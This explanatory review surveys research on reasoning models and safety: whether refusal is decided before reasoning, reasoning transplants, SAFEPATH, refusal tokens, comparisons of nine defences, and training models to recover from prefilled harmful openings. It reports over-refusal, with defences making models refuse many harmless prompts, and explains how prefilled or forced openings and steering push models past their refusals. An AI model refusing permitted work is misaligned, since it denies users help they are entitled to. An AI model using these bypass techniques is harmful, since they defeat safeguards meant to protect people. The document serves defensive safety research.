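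Developers of reasoning models now offer similar controls as ordinary settings. Kou and colleagues used an on-off switch for DeepSeek-V4, effort levels from minimal to high for GPT-5, and token budgets for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which requires at least 128 thinking tokens and can't turn thinking off. Not all of these settings force tokens. Qwen3's switch inserts an empty thinking block, but OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models have learned to think more or less according to an effort level in the system instructions.

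A setting still leaves someone to choose how much thinking each question deserves. AdaptThink trains the model to make that choice with its first token, by either closing the thinking block at once or starting to think. For a problem x and a response y, the training signal is

A(x, y) = R(x, y) + δ · 1[y₁ = end marker] − R_ref(x)

R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The middle term adds a small bonus δ if the response skips thinking, and R_ref is the original model's average accuracy on the problem. With δ at 0.05, skipping raises the expected reward only if it lowers accuracy by less than five percentage points. For example, training favours skipping if a model solves a problem on 90% of attempts with thinking and 87% without, but it favours thinking if the accuracy without thinking is only 60%.

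The original model almost never closes the reasoning block immediately, so ordinary reinforcement learning would have almost no such responses to reward. Safety training has a similar problem, with few compliant openings to penalize. Zhang and colleagues solved this by forcing the first token during training, starting half of the samples with the end marker and half with a typical first word such as "Alright". Responses on MATH-500 fell below 2,000 tokens with this step, but without it they shrank only to about 3,500 and then grew again.

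After training, the 7-billion-parameter model made the choice without any forcing:

| Test | Accuracy | Average tokens | Responses that skipped thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.9% → 91.0% | 682 → 309 | 99.6% |
| MATH-500 | 90.2% → 92.0% | 3,674 → 1,875 | 76.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 53.5% → 55.6% | 10,306 → 8,599 | 6.3% |

The model skipped thinking mostly where an empty thinking block had done little harm to the original model's performance. The gains in accuracy may come more from the extra training than from letting the model choose whether to think. A rival method that rewarded shorter responses but never skipped thinking also raised average accuracy, by 1.0 point compared with AdaptThink's 2.3. However, it shortened responses by only 9%, while AdaptThink shortened them by 40%.

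The developer sets the size of the bonus, δ, to control how much accuracy to trade for shorter responses. With δ at zero, the 1.5-billion-parameter model still skipped reasoning on at least half of the GSM8K and MATH-500 problems, and its average accuracy rose by 5.5 points. Raising δ to 0.1 cut response length by 64.5% and left accuracy half a point below the original model's.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the reasoning had merely moved into the answer. Among the 7-billion-parameter model's responses without thinking, the share containing words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" rose from 0.9% to 4.2%. The increase is small, but searching for these words misses plain step-by-step working, which is most of what Lei and colleagues found in answers with thinking off. Both models were trained only on mathematics problems. On multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, they skipped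 thinking about 16% of the time, and their responses were still more than 30% shorter than before training.

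## Whether a reasoning model has decided to refuse before it reasons

Turning off a reasoning model's thinking usually doesn't change whether it refuses a request, though it can halve the model's accuracy on hard mathematics problems. Ri and colleagues tested four open-weight models with thinking on and off: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They sampled 32 replies to each prompt in each mode and counted the prompt as refused if more than half of the replies were refusals. Between 70% and 97% of prompts had the same label in both modes, depending on the model and whether the prompts were harmful or harmless.

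Where thinking did change the label, no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Thinking tended to make Qwen3-8B, Olmo and Phi comply more with both, and GPT-OSS-20B refuse more of both. Forcing the models to think for longer than they otherwise would have changed little.

A model that gives the same result with thinking on and off may still use its reasoning when thinking is on. It could reach the same decision through a quick process in one mode and a slower one in the other. Ri and colleagues therefore looked for signs of the decision inside the model before the reasoning began, and checked whether the reasoning then changed it.

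### Reading the outcome at the first thinking token

The experiment used 2,500 harmful prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards and 6,750 harmless ones chosen to provoke mistaken refusals. Each model answered every prompt once. Four classifiers then judged each answer, which counted as a refusal if at least three classified it as one. The probe was used to predict this label from the final-layer activations at the first token of the thinking block.

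The probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a refused prompt above an answered one, was between 0.84 and 0.95 when measured separately on harmful and harmless prompts. Mixing the two kinds of prompt raised it to between 0.90 and 0.97. The separate figures are better evidence that the probe predicts refusal, because a probe can do well on a mixture just by telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

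AUROC only measures ranking, and a prediction also needs a cutoff. With a cutoff, the probe's accuracy was 76% to 88%, averaged equally over refusals and compliant replies, compared with 50% for guessing.

A second probe, given only the word at that position, had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.60. For Olmo it was exactly 0.5, as expected if the model always began its thinking with the same word. A word that is the same before refusals and answers can't determine which one follows. The activations at that position also carry information from the prompt, which must be what the first probe uses. So the outcome can be predictable from the activations at the first thinking token without that token causing it.

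Probes at 20 positions in the user's request predicted the outcome poorly until near the end, where they did much better. This makes sense because a model can't assess a request before it has processed all of it.

But being able to predict a decision from a model's activations doesn't show that the model has already made it. The activations at the end of a prompt contain a detailed representation of the request, and the request largely determines whether the model will refuse. A separate classifier that read only the prompt might also predict many of the refusals, even though it plays no part in the decision. Ri and colleagues' control used the first word of the thinking, not the words of the prompt, so it doesn't show how much better the activations predict refusals than the request itself does.

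The signal also weakens once the reasoning starts. Ri and colleagues measured the gap between refusals and compliant replies at each point t with a *Fisher discriminant ratio*:

J(t) = ‖μ_R(t) − μ_C(t)‖² / S(t)

Here μ_R and μ_C are the average activations for the two groups, and S is the spread within them. In these four models and five others, the ratio was high at the first token, fell through most of the reasoning and rose again at the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues saw a similar dip when they predicted whether a model would call a tool. Their probe was least accurate about 5% of the way through the reasoning, although its predictions before and after the reasoning agreed more than 80% of the time.

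The decision might become less settled in the middle of the reasoning, or the activations there might mostly represent the sentence the model is writing, which would make the same signal smaller relative to everything else. The ratio can't distinguish these possibilities.

### How often the outcome changes during the reasoning

To see when the outcome becomes fixed, Ri and colleagues sampled eight pieces of reasoning for each prompt and cut each one off after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. After each cut, they sampled eight final responses. If q is the share of those eight that refuse, then

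continuation variance = the average of 4q(1 − q) over the pieces of reasoning

It is 0 if all eight responses agree and 1 if they split evenly. If one response differs from the other seven, the value is 4 × ⅛ × ⅞, or about 0.44. If a coin toss decided each response, the average would be 0.875 rather than 1, because eight tosses often don't split evenly.

In all four models, the variance was below 0.2 after the first 20% of the reasoning and then fell further. A value of 0.2 would result if a little under half of the pieces of reasoning each led to one dissenting response and the rest led to none. Ri and colleagues conclude that the models rarely depart from a course set early in the reasoning.

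The coin is a weak baseline, though. Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harmful prompts and refused only 6.0% of the harmless ones, so its responses to most prompts would agree with each other even if none of its reasoning were fixed. The measure also compares only responses that follow the same cut, so a model that always refused when cut off at 20% of its reasoning and always complied after all of it would score zero at both points. The comparison of thinking on and off suggests that such changes are uncommon, but in most of the models compliance rose somewhat as they were allowed more of their reasoning.

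Ri and colleagues tested the apparent deliberation more directly. They had three other language models label each sentence of the reasoning as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of the reasoning traces switched between refusal and compliance at least once. For each switch, they cut the reasoning off before and after it and sampled 100 final responses from each point.

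An outcome counted as *locked* if at least 95% of the responses before the change already agreed. About 74% of the changes happened when the outcome was locked (72.8% to 76.6%, depending on the model). A model that was already almost certain to comply could still write several sentences about why it should perhaps refuse. Of all the changes, 71% to 92% had no statistically significant effect on the responses. Of those that had a significant effect, 87% to 98% moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested, so some of the deliberation did influence the decision.

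These figures probably understate the influence of the reasoning. The three labelling models gave the same label to only 64% of the sentences, so some of the changes of side that had no effect may have been mislabelled. Cutting the reasoning off right after a doubt also prevents the model from developing it. Still, neither problem would easily explain why most changes came when nearly every response already agreed.

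### Requests on which the reasoning decides

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, used a better baseline than chance. For each of 2,446 prompts, they sampled five pieces of reasoning and five responses after each. A judge model scored every response from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. They compared the variation in scores across all 25 responses to a prompt with the variation among the five that shared the same reasoning.

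| Model | Standard deviation, same prompt | Standard deviation, same prompt and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the reasoning reduced the variation in outcomes in every model, which suggests that the reasoning often determines the outcome when the prompt leaves it open. If the outcome were settled before the reasoning began, fixing the reasoning shouldn't have had this effect.

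However, part of the reduction comes from the grouping itself. Dividing 25 responses into groups of five at random also lowers the average standard deviation, by more than half if only one response differs from the rest. This effect is much too small to explain the drop for GPT-OSS-20B, but it might explain the drop for Qwen3-8B.

The small numbers in the first column help reconcile these results with those of Ri and colleagues, who also tested Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. In both models, the prompt alone nearly determines whether the model refuses most requests. An average over all requests will therefore make the reasoning look unimportant, even if it determines the outcome for the few others.

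Yamaguchi and colleagues then studied 32 of those contested requests for each of two models. They restarted the model after each sentence of its reasoning and recorded when the outcome stopped varying. This often happened after the first sentence in the distilled Llama model, but gradually in GPT-OSS-20B. The models differ in size and training, so either could explain the difference.

The first sentence had a large effect in the distilled model. For one harmful request, the researchers took five opening sentences with similar meanings from the model's own reasoning and forced each one 15 times. The average compliance score ranged from 0.00 to 0.98 across the sentences. The distilled Qwen model, which learned from the same teacher, showed broadly the same pattern. All five sentences began with the same two words, so later words in the sentence caused the difference.

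A model can also abandon a refusal at the end of its reasoning. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked a probe's refusal score through the reasoning of models with weak safety training. On harmful requests, the score stayed high until the last few tokens before the answer, then dropped sharply. Models with better safety training had little or no drop. When the researchers closed the thinking block early in two distilled models, the drop was smaller and refusals increased.

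The two probes do different things, so this result need not contradict the idea of an early decision. Ri and colleagues trained theirs at the first thinking token to predict what the model would eventually do. If a model regularly recognizes harm and complies anyway, such a probe can learn to predict compliance. Yin and colleagues trained a single probe on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, then applied it at every position. That probe may partly detect harm, in which case its high score during the reasoning means the model recognized the danger, not that it was going to refuse.

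### Reasoning transplanted from another model

Almost all the reasoning described so far was the tested model's own. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) forced models to continue from another model's reasoning. They took the first 200 words of a donor model's reasoning about a harmful request, placed them at the start of the recipient's thinking block and let the recipient finish. The donors were the least safe (1.5 billion parameters) and the safest (32 billion) of five models DeepSeek had distilled from R1.

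The table gives the percentage of final responses to 313 harmful requests that a judge model considered safe, with relative changes in brackets.

| Recipient | No inserted text | Text from the 1.5B model | Text from the 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen-1.5B | 14.0 | 13.3 (own text) | 51.1 (+265%) |
| Distilled Qwen-7B | 35.9 | 20.8 (−42%) | 63.6 (+77%) |
| Distilled Llama-8B | 57.8 | 45.1 (−22%) | 71.2 (+23%) |
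| Distilled Qwen-14B | 67.8 | 47.6 (−30%) | 69.3 (+2%) |
| Distilled Qwen-32B | 72.2 | 35.1 (−51%) | 74.4 (own text) |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.2 | 76.7 (−19%) | 84.4 (−11%) |

Peng and colleagues report that text from the least safe model lowered the other four distilled models' scores by 36.4% on average, and that text from the safest raised scores by 91.7%. Both figures average relative changes, which makes the effect of the safest model's text look much larger than that of the least safe model's. The smallest model started at only 14.0, so its gain of 37 points counts as 265% and makes up nearly three quarters of the sum of the gains averaged to get 91.7%. Without that model, the average gain is 34%. In percentage points, the average loss (21) and the average gain (20) are almost equal.

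The two models that received their own text hardly changed, so inserting text doesn't affect safety by itself. The effect depends on the content of the donor's text, or at least on the fact that another model wrote it. It also depends on the recipient, since the distilled Qwen-14B remained safe more than twice as often as the 7B version after the same unsafe text.

Qwen3-4B became less safe with text from either donor. It comes from a different model family than the donors, so their text may do some harm simply because Qwen3-4B would not have written it. But the safer donor normally scores only 72.2 on safety, compared with 95.2 for Qwen3-4B, which scored 84.4 with that donor's text. The drop may just reflect the donor's lower safety.

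A test on harmless requests favours the second explanation. Qwen3-4B normally gave helpful replies 84.0% of the time. Its rate was 84.8% after its own text and 93.2% after text from the 32B model, whose normal rate was 97.2%. Text from Qwen3-4B lowered the 32B model's rate to 88.0%. Each model moved towards the other's normal behaviour when given the other's text, and text from another model didn't always make a model less helpful.

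Two hundred words are enough for a model to restate the request, settle on an aim and begin to plan an answer. The experiment therefore shows that an early stretch of reasoning can change the outcome, but not that the first few tokens can.

### How a predictable decision can be overturned

The transplanted reasoning affected the outcome even though it left the activations over the prompt unchanged, so those activations don't determine the outcome by themselves. A probe may still predict the outcome from them very well, because it only has to work for reasoning that the model is likely to write.

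For a prompt x and a piece of reasoning r, the chance of a refusal is

P(refusal | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(refusal | x, r)

where the sum runs over all the reasoning the model might write. The imaginary model A from the first section works the same way, with openings in place of reasoning. It gives a harmless reply about 97% of the time, so a probe that predicts one will nearly always be right, but forcing the rare compliant opening makes 90% of its replies harmful. The probe's accuracy depends mainly on the first factor, P(r | x), while a transplant replaces r and tests the second.

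Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found both patterns in the same models. They gave five small chat models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about history contains an anachronism. On that task, a probe applied just before the reasoning predicted the final answer with an AUROC of at least 0.988. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed the answer in 2% to 14% of cases, while replacing it with misleading reasoning, edited from the model's own, changed the answer in 52% to 78%. Cox and colleagues call such an answer "held defeasibly", meaning that it is present before the reasoning but the reasoning can still change it.

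The same probably applies to many refusals, although the initial tendency must vary in strength. On questions about whether an action was socially acceptable, misleading reasoning changed only 10% to 38% of answers. On logic problems, where the models depended more on their reasoning, the probes were much weaker, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.88. Contested requests may resemble the logic problems, since the model has no firm answer until it has written something.

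But no one has run the probe and the transplant on the same reasoning model with the same requests. Ri and colleagues didn't insert foreign reasoning to test how firm the early decision was. Peng and colleagues did insert it, and then trained models to recover from it, but they didn't check whether the outcomes it overturned had been predictable.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

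The early signal could affect the outcome in two ways. It might act directly on the final response, regardless of the reasoning, or it might shape the reasoning, which then determines the response. A probe would predict the outcome equally well in both cases, so its accuracy cannot distinguish them. Comparing ordinary refusals with ordinary answers cannot distinguish them either, because the signal and the reasoning nearly always agree.

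Researchers could test whether the signal at the end of the prompt affects the response directly or through the reasoning text. They would take a request that the model reliably refuses, record its reasoning, and steer the activations at the end of the prompt towards compliance. In one condition, they would force the model to repeat the recorded reasoning word for word before it responds. In the other, they would let it write new reasoning. If the model complies in both conditions, the signal acts directly. If it complies only when it can write new reasoning, the signal acts through the text.

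Existing steering experiments come close to answering this question. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B towards using a tool when a user asked it to play a song and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model reasoned that it couldn't play music. With steering, it reasoned that the right action was to set the volume to 100. Steering with a direction from an unrelated task never changed the model's decision, so the effect was specific to the tool-use direction. But the reasoning and the action changed together, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model decided before it reasoned.

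In some of the cases that Cox and colleagues studied, the reasoning stayed correct and only the answer changed. One steered model restated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then rejected the statement that they were. This looks like an earlier decision affecting the answer directly, rather than through the reasoning. However, both teams kept steering while the model wrote, so they may have pushed the final answer itself instead of changing an earlier decision. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer.

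A signal that a probe can detect may also have little or no effect on the model's answers. When Cox and colleagues repeated their tests on GPT-OSS-20B, the probe predicted answers about anachronisms with an AUROC above 0.9, but steering along its direction hardly changed them. They suggest that reasoning models depend more on what they write. The steering method could also have failed. GPT-OSS-20B has a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the network for each token, and Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering tests because they believed it needed a different technique.

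Another comparison would settle whether reasoning written by a different model lowers the refusal rate regardless of its content. For the same request, researchers could force reasoning from the model itself and from another model, using text from each that normally leads to refusal and text that normally leads to compliance. The source of the text would be responsible if even the other model's refusing text lowered the refusal rate. If compliant text had the same effect whichever model wrote it, the cause would be its content.

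Some evidence suggests that who wrote the reasoning matters, but in the opposite direction from the worry about Qwen3-4B. *Thought Branches* (2025), a study of models' decisions about blackmail and whistleblowing, reports that sentences written by hand or by other models had close to zero effect when inserted into a model's reasoning. The models often ignored them or quickly moved on. Sentences resampled from the model itself changed its plans more often. If this holds for refusals, transplants understate how much a model's own reasoning matters, although Peng and colleagues inserted much longer passages, and at the very start.

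The hard part would be collecting the model's own compliant reasoning for requests it almost always refuses. Yamaguchi and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing requests that the model sometimes refused and sometimes complied with, but an early decision is least likely on those requests.

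## Starting the reply or the reasoning with a safety cue

Starting the thinking block with text from a safer model can make a model refuse more harmful requests, so a developer could put a safety cue there. A plain refusal would be a poor cue because it makes a model refuse everything. A useful cue has to appear only on requests the model should refuse, or still allow the model to answer.

### An eight-token safety phrase

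*SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) trains reasoning models to begin their thinking about harmful requests with the eight-token phrase "Let's think about safety first". The training examples stop after the phrase and leave the thinking block open, so the model learns to write this opening, but the examples don't train it on what to write next.

The experiments used two of DeepSeek's distilled models, Qwen-7B and Llama-8B, which have weak safety training. Llama-8B was trained on 40 harmful prompts, along with 40 mathematics problems with full solutions to preserve its reasoning. Training took 20 steps and lasted a minute and a half. In a separate test, as few as eight harmful examples greatly reduced harmful output.

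The main comparisons were with Direct Refusal, which trains a model to refuse as soon as it starts thinking, and SafeChain, which trains it on complete examples of safe reasoning and safe answers. Each took more than seven hours to train. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, in per cent:

| Measure | Original | Direct Refusal | SafeChain | SAFEPATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, StrongReject | 37.3 | 20.8 | 17.3 | 0.0 |
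| Harmfulness, BeaverTails | 36.2 | 16.5 | 34.0 | 7.7 |
| Attack success, average of five attacks | 52.6 | 47.8 | 52.5 | 8.8 |
| Accuracy, MATH-500 | 90.4 | 86.6 | 86.2 | 84.0 |
| Accuracy, AIME 2024 | 53.3 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 50.0 |

Jeung and colleagues report that the method reduces harmful output by 90.0% (89.5% when calculated from the two harmfulness scores in the table) and blocks 83.3% of jailbreak attempts, which aim to get past a model's refusals. The 83.3% is the relative fall in the average attack success rate, from 52.6% to 8.8%. Almost half of the attempts had already failed against the original model, and about 91% failed after training.

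The method did worst against an automated attack that repeatedly rewrites its request, which still succeeded 26.3% of the time. The relative improvement was smallest for prefilling, where the success rate fell from 18.1% to 8.6%. This is presumably because the attacker's sentence takes the safety phrase's place, so the model can write the phrase only later, if at all.

The mathematics results only partly support the paper's claim that the method preserves reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 fell by 6.4 points, or about 32 of the 500 problems, which is a larger drop than with either rival method. On AIME, it solved only one fewer problem out of 30, compared with five fewer under each rival method. The 7-billion-parameter model's scores barely fell on either test, even though its safety training included no mathematics.

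### Why the phrase does not mention refusing

Jeung and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter model with two blunter phrases, one for calling the request harmful and one for declining to answer for safety reasons. Both lowered the BeaverTails score further, to 2.7% and 2.0%. But accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 47.6% with the first and 75.8% with the second, because the models also used these phrases on ordinary problems.

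One problem is to work out what a million lire is worth in dollars, given the price of a scoop of gelato in both currencies. The model with the first phrase wrote that it shouldn't help, and the one with the second cited the risk of financial loss. The SAFEPATH model also began with its safety phrase. In its thinking, it recommended an online currency converter and used a made-up exchange rate to get $1,000, but in its answer it solved the problem properly and got $1,250.

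So the phrase "Let's think about safety first" also appears in responses to harmless requests, but the method still works because almost anything can follow that phrase. A refusal opening is much harder to continue with a calculation.

The phrase also recurs later in the text. It appeared 0.22 times per MATH-500 problem on average, 1.71 times per StrongReject request and more than eight times per request under the rewriting attack. Jeung and colleagues interpret this as the model checking itself again whenever its reasoning approaches something harmful. But the model could also be stuck in a loop, and the counts don't distinguish the two. In one of their published examples, the model repeats the phrase and similar advice in both its thinking and its answer, without addressing the request.

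### Training the phrase or prefilling it

An untrained version of the method prefills the phrase at the start of every thinking block, whereas the trained model writes it mostly on harmful requests. The table compares both versions against an empty thinking block, again for the 8-billion-parameter model and in per cent. Harmfulness is the average of the two scores above.

| Measure | Original | Phrase trained | Phrase prefilled | Empty thinking block |
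|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 36.8 | 3.9 | 15.3 | 4.1 |
| MATH-500 | 90.4 | 84.0 | 80.6 | 86.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 40.0 |

Prefilling the phrase on every harmful request left about four times as much harm as training the model to produce it. If training had only made the phrase more likely, prefilling should have worked at least as well, since the continuation would come from the same distribution. Training must therefore have also changed what the model writes after the phrase. No example covered that part, but twenty steps of training on eight tokens alter the parameters that produce the rest of the text too.

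The empty block made this model about as harmless as the trained phrase did, and it needs no training. But it again lowers accuracy on hard problems, especially in larger models. For the distilled model with 14 billion parameters, an empty block cut accuracy on AIME from 70.0% to 13.3%, while accuracy with the prefilled phrase was 73.3%. A developer who wants the reasoning therefore has good reason to prefer the prefilled phrase.

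Jeung and colleagues also tried putting a safety reminder at the end of the thinking. Harmfulness on StrongReject was 18 to 30 points higher than with the phrase at the start. The two reminders were worded differently, so position may not explain the whole difference, but the result fits the evidence that later reasoning seldom reverses the direction set at the start.

### A refusal token with a threshold

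Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues put a safety cue at the start of the reply itself in *Refusal Tokens* (2024), five months before SAFEPATH. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3 8B on replies that each began with one of two new tokens, a refuse token before refusals and a respond token before answers. The model learned to predict the first token and then refuse or answer to match it.

The refuse token's probability is available before the model starts its reply, so the software can compare it with a threshold T and write the refuse token whenever the probability is above T. Lowering T produces more refusals without retraining. In the paper's example, a user asks when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*. With a low threshold, the model rejects the premise and names H. G. Wells as the author, but with a high one it answers that Orwell wrote the book in 1952.

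Jain and colleagues also trained a version with a separate token for each of five kinds of refusal, of which safety is only one. Suppose a question has no definite answer, and the model gives these probabilities to the possible first tokens:

| First token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Respond | 0.80 |
| Refuse, indeterminate question | 0.14 |
| Refuse, any of the other four kinds | 0.06 in total |

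With ordinary sampling, the model begins with one of the refusal tokens 20% of the time. Suppose the developer instead sets a threshold of 0.1 for indeterminate questions. The token for that category has a probability of 0.14, the highest of any refusal token, so the software always writes it. At a threshold of 0.2, the software writes the most likely token overall, which is the respond token. If the safety token had the 0.14 probability instead, neither threshold would cause a refusal, because the threshold applies only to the chosen category.

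In one test, Jain and colleagues set a threshold of 0.1 for two separate refuse tokens, one for indeterminate questions and one for questions that treat the model as a person. Correct refusals rose from 85.6% to 93.6% in the first category and from 85.2% to 90.1% in the second. Refusals of 379 harmless questions that resemble ones the model should refuse rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. With a single refuse token for all categories, the same threshold raised refusals of these harmless questions from 13.3% to 22.8%. The test probably overstates the gain from separate tokens a little, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same questions they used for the test.

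The token is a strong cue but doesn't guarantee the outcome. With a single refuse token, the model refused 97% of the time after writing it and 14% of the time after writing the respond token. Many of the mismatches were replies that disclaimed having opinions and then answered the question.

Ordinary refusal words are a less reliable signal. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) describes a classifier that uses only the probabilities of such words. It caught harmful requests at similar rates on three models, but it flagged many more harmless requests on Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B than on Qwen3-8B.

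Anyone who can write the respond token can skip the check, so a refusal token is as exposed to forcing as any other opening. Jain and colleagues reply that users of a company's interface shouldn't have access to that token. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) removed the need for the token to come first in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*. They trained three small models to produce a warning token at any point in a harmful reply, with a KL penalty that keeps the text after the token close to what the original model would have written. The company that runs the model monitors the token's probability, including over text that a user has prefilled, and blocks the reply if the probability passes a threshold as low as 0.001. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can ignore the warning.

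According to *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), Alagharu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with refusal tokens to create separate directions in its activations for different categories of refusal.

### Nine defences on four reasoning models

A defence that lowers harmful output may have improved the model's judgement or just made it more cautious. To find out which, Ri and colleagues tested nine defences on the four reasoning models from their study of early decisions. They measured how often the models complied with that study's 2,500 harmful prompts and how often they refused 2,885 of its harmless ones.

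Three of the defences add text while the model is thinking:

- SAFEPATH, in its prefilled form only.
- PSR, which stops every 32 tokens to ask the model whether its text is harmful and discards the latest piece if it says yes.
- SafeRemind, which inserts a question about harm when the model suddenly becomes more certain of its next words.

The other six train the model. STAR-1, SafeKey, R1-ACT and ThinkSafe fine-tune it on examples of reasoning about safety, while STAIR and RAPO also use rewards or preferences that favor safer reasoning.

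None of the 36 combinations of model and defence lowered both rates. Most lowered harmful compliance and raised over-refusal. STAR-1 did the opposite on GPT-OSS-20B, cutting over-refusal from 44.9% to 14.8% while harmful compliance rose from 26.5% to 71.7%. The table shows two of the defences, with harmful compliance first and over-refusal second:

| Model | Original | SAFEPATH, prefilled | RAPO |
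|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% / 6.0% | 68.2% / 13.5% | 34.7% / 35.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% / 21.2% | 30.7% / 49.1% | 17.7% / 49.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% / 38.5% | 31.9% / 71.9% | 55.4% / 53.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% / 44.9% | 22.5% / 48.8% | 44.0% / 67.5% |

Ri and colleagues conclude that the defences mostly trade one kind of error for the other. A rough check is to add the rate of compliance with harmful prompts to the rate of refusal of harmless ones. A model that refused any request with probability p would comply with 1 − p of the harmful prompts and refuse p of the harmless ones, so its rates would add up to 100%. Qwen3-8B starts at 92.9%, barely better than refusing at random. The safety phrase lowers the sum to 81.7% and RAPO lowers it to 69.7%, so the extra refusals fell more heavily on harmful prompts. Olmo improves by similar amounts. GPT-OSS-20B gains nothing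 from the phrase, and Phi-4-Reasoning goes from 85.8% to 103.8%, slightly worse than refusing at random.

Requiring a defence to lower both rates is therefore a stricter test than requiring it to help. But a lower sum doesn't prove better judgement. A model that rarely refuses can lower its sum just by becoming more cautious, as long as its first extra refusals go to the most suspicious requests. A fair comparison would make the same model equally cautious in some other way, for instance with a threshold on a refusal token, but Ri and colleagues didn't run one.

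They again counted the switches between refusal and compliance in the reasoning, this time to check whether the defences made the models deliberate more. The prefilled safety phrase reduced these switches by 40% to 82%, depending on the model. Switches that significantly changed the likely outcome fell by 29% to 85%. Among the trained models, ThinkSafe and STAIR also reduced both kinds of switch. STAR-1 and SafeKey made the outcome harder to predict at the first thinking token and largely preserved the outcome-changing ones, but no method consistently added any.

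The drop is good evidence that the phrase doesn't work by prompting longer deliberation. It's weaker evidence that the models think less carefully, because a model that correctly identifies a harmful request in its first sentence doesn't need to change its position later. That explanation is hard to defend for Phi-4-Reasoning, which ended up refusing 71.9% of the harmless prompts.

### What the defences' own results say about over-refusal

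In the refusal-token result, two kinds of correct refusal rose and refusals of harmless questions stayed almost the same, which shows that a cue at the start of the reply can be selective. However, those harmless questions are a mild test. Ri and colleagues included the same 379 questions in their harmless set, and their four original models refused only 0.1% to 3.0% of them. The same models refused 6.4% to 58.1% of the harder OR-Bench questions. The two categories that Jain and colleagues adjusted also had little to do with danger.

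Jeung and colleagues didn't use an over-refusal benchmark. The trained models scored almost the same on general knowledge as before, so they hadn't begun refusing everything, but exam questions rarely look dangerous. A stronger defence of SAFEPATH is that Ri and colleagues tested only the prefilled version, which adds the safety phrase even for harmless requests. The trained version might do better because it can leave the phrase out, or worse because its training changed more than the opening. Nobody has yet tested it on harmless questions that look dangerous.

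### Harmful reasoning before a safe answer

Ri and colleagues judged only the final answers, so a reply counted as safe even if the model reasoned through something dangerous before refusing. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) calls such a reply a *leak*. In one of the paper's examples, GLM-Z1-9B was asked about poisoning someone. It refused and pointed to emergency services, but its reasoning had already covered methods and ways to avoid detection.

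They gave about 41,000 prompts to each of 15 reasoning models. Two judge models scored the reasoning and the answer separately from 1 to 5 on twenty safety principles. They counted a leak when the reasoning had an average score of at least 4 on one or more principles and the answer averaged below 4 on all of them. The leak rate ranged from 0.02% (about eight prompts) for GPT-OSS-20B to 3.05% (about 1,250) for DeepMath-Zero-7B. It was 0.08% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.49% for Gemini Pro 3.1.

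These rates are low partly because most of the prompts led to nothing severe in either the reasoning or the answer. The share of refusals that follow harmful reasoning would be more useful for judging a defence, but these rates don't show it. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss the reverse failure, a harmful answer after reasoning that looked safe. This failure occurred on 0.03% to 1.69% of prompts and was more common than leaks in six of the 15 models.

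A defence can also reduce unsafe reasoning much more than unsafe answers. Li and colleagues steered the activations of MiMo-7B-RL-Zero away from directions associated with unsafe text and tested the model on 2,000 new prompts. Cases of unsafe reasoning fell from 237 to 54, while unsafe answers fell only from 212 to 161. The same could be true of SAFEPATH because it acts on the reasoning first, but its published harmfulness scores don't separate reasoning from answers.

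## Training models to recover from a bad opening

A safety cue at the start of a reply protects a model only if nobody else writes the opening. Developers can instead train the model to recover from a bad opening, whoever wrote it. Qi and colleagues tried this in June 2024, in the paper where they identified shallow safety alignment. They also proposed a way to protect refusal openings during later fine-tuning.

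### Recovery examples

In ordinary safety training data, the model refuses from the first word. Qi and colleagues instead built examples in which the reply begins to answer a harmful request, then breaks off and refuses. They give the model the request and the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and train it to continue with a refusal.

Training minimizes

α × E[−log P(r | x, h₁ … hₖ)] + (1 − α) × E[−log P(y′ | x′)]

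where E is an average over the training data. The refusal term leaves out the harmful tokens themselves, so the model doesn't learn to write them. Half of the time k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The other term covers harmless instructions x′ with the answers y′ that the model gave before this training, to keep its normal behaviour in place. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2 and used 256 harmful examples to train Llama-2-7B-Chat.

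| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 prefilled tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 prefilled tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 prefilled tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 prefilled tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
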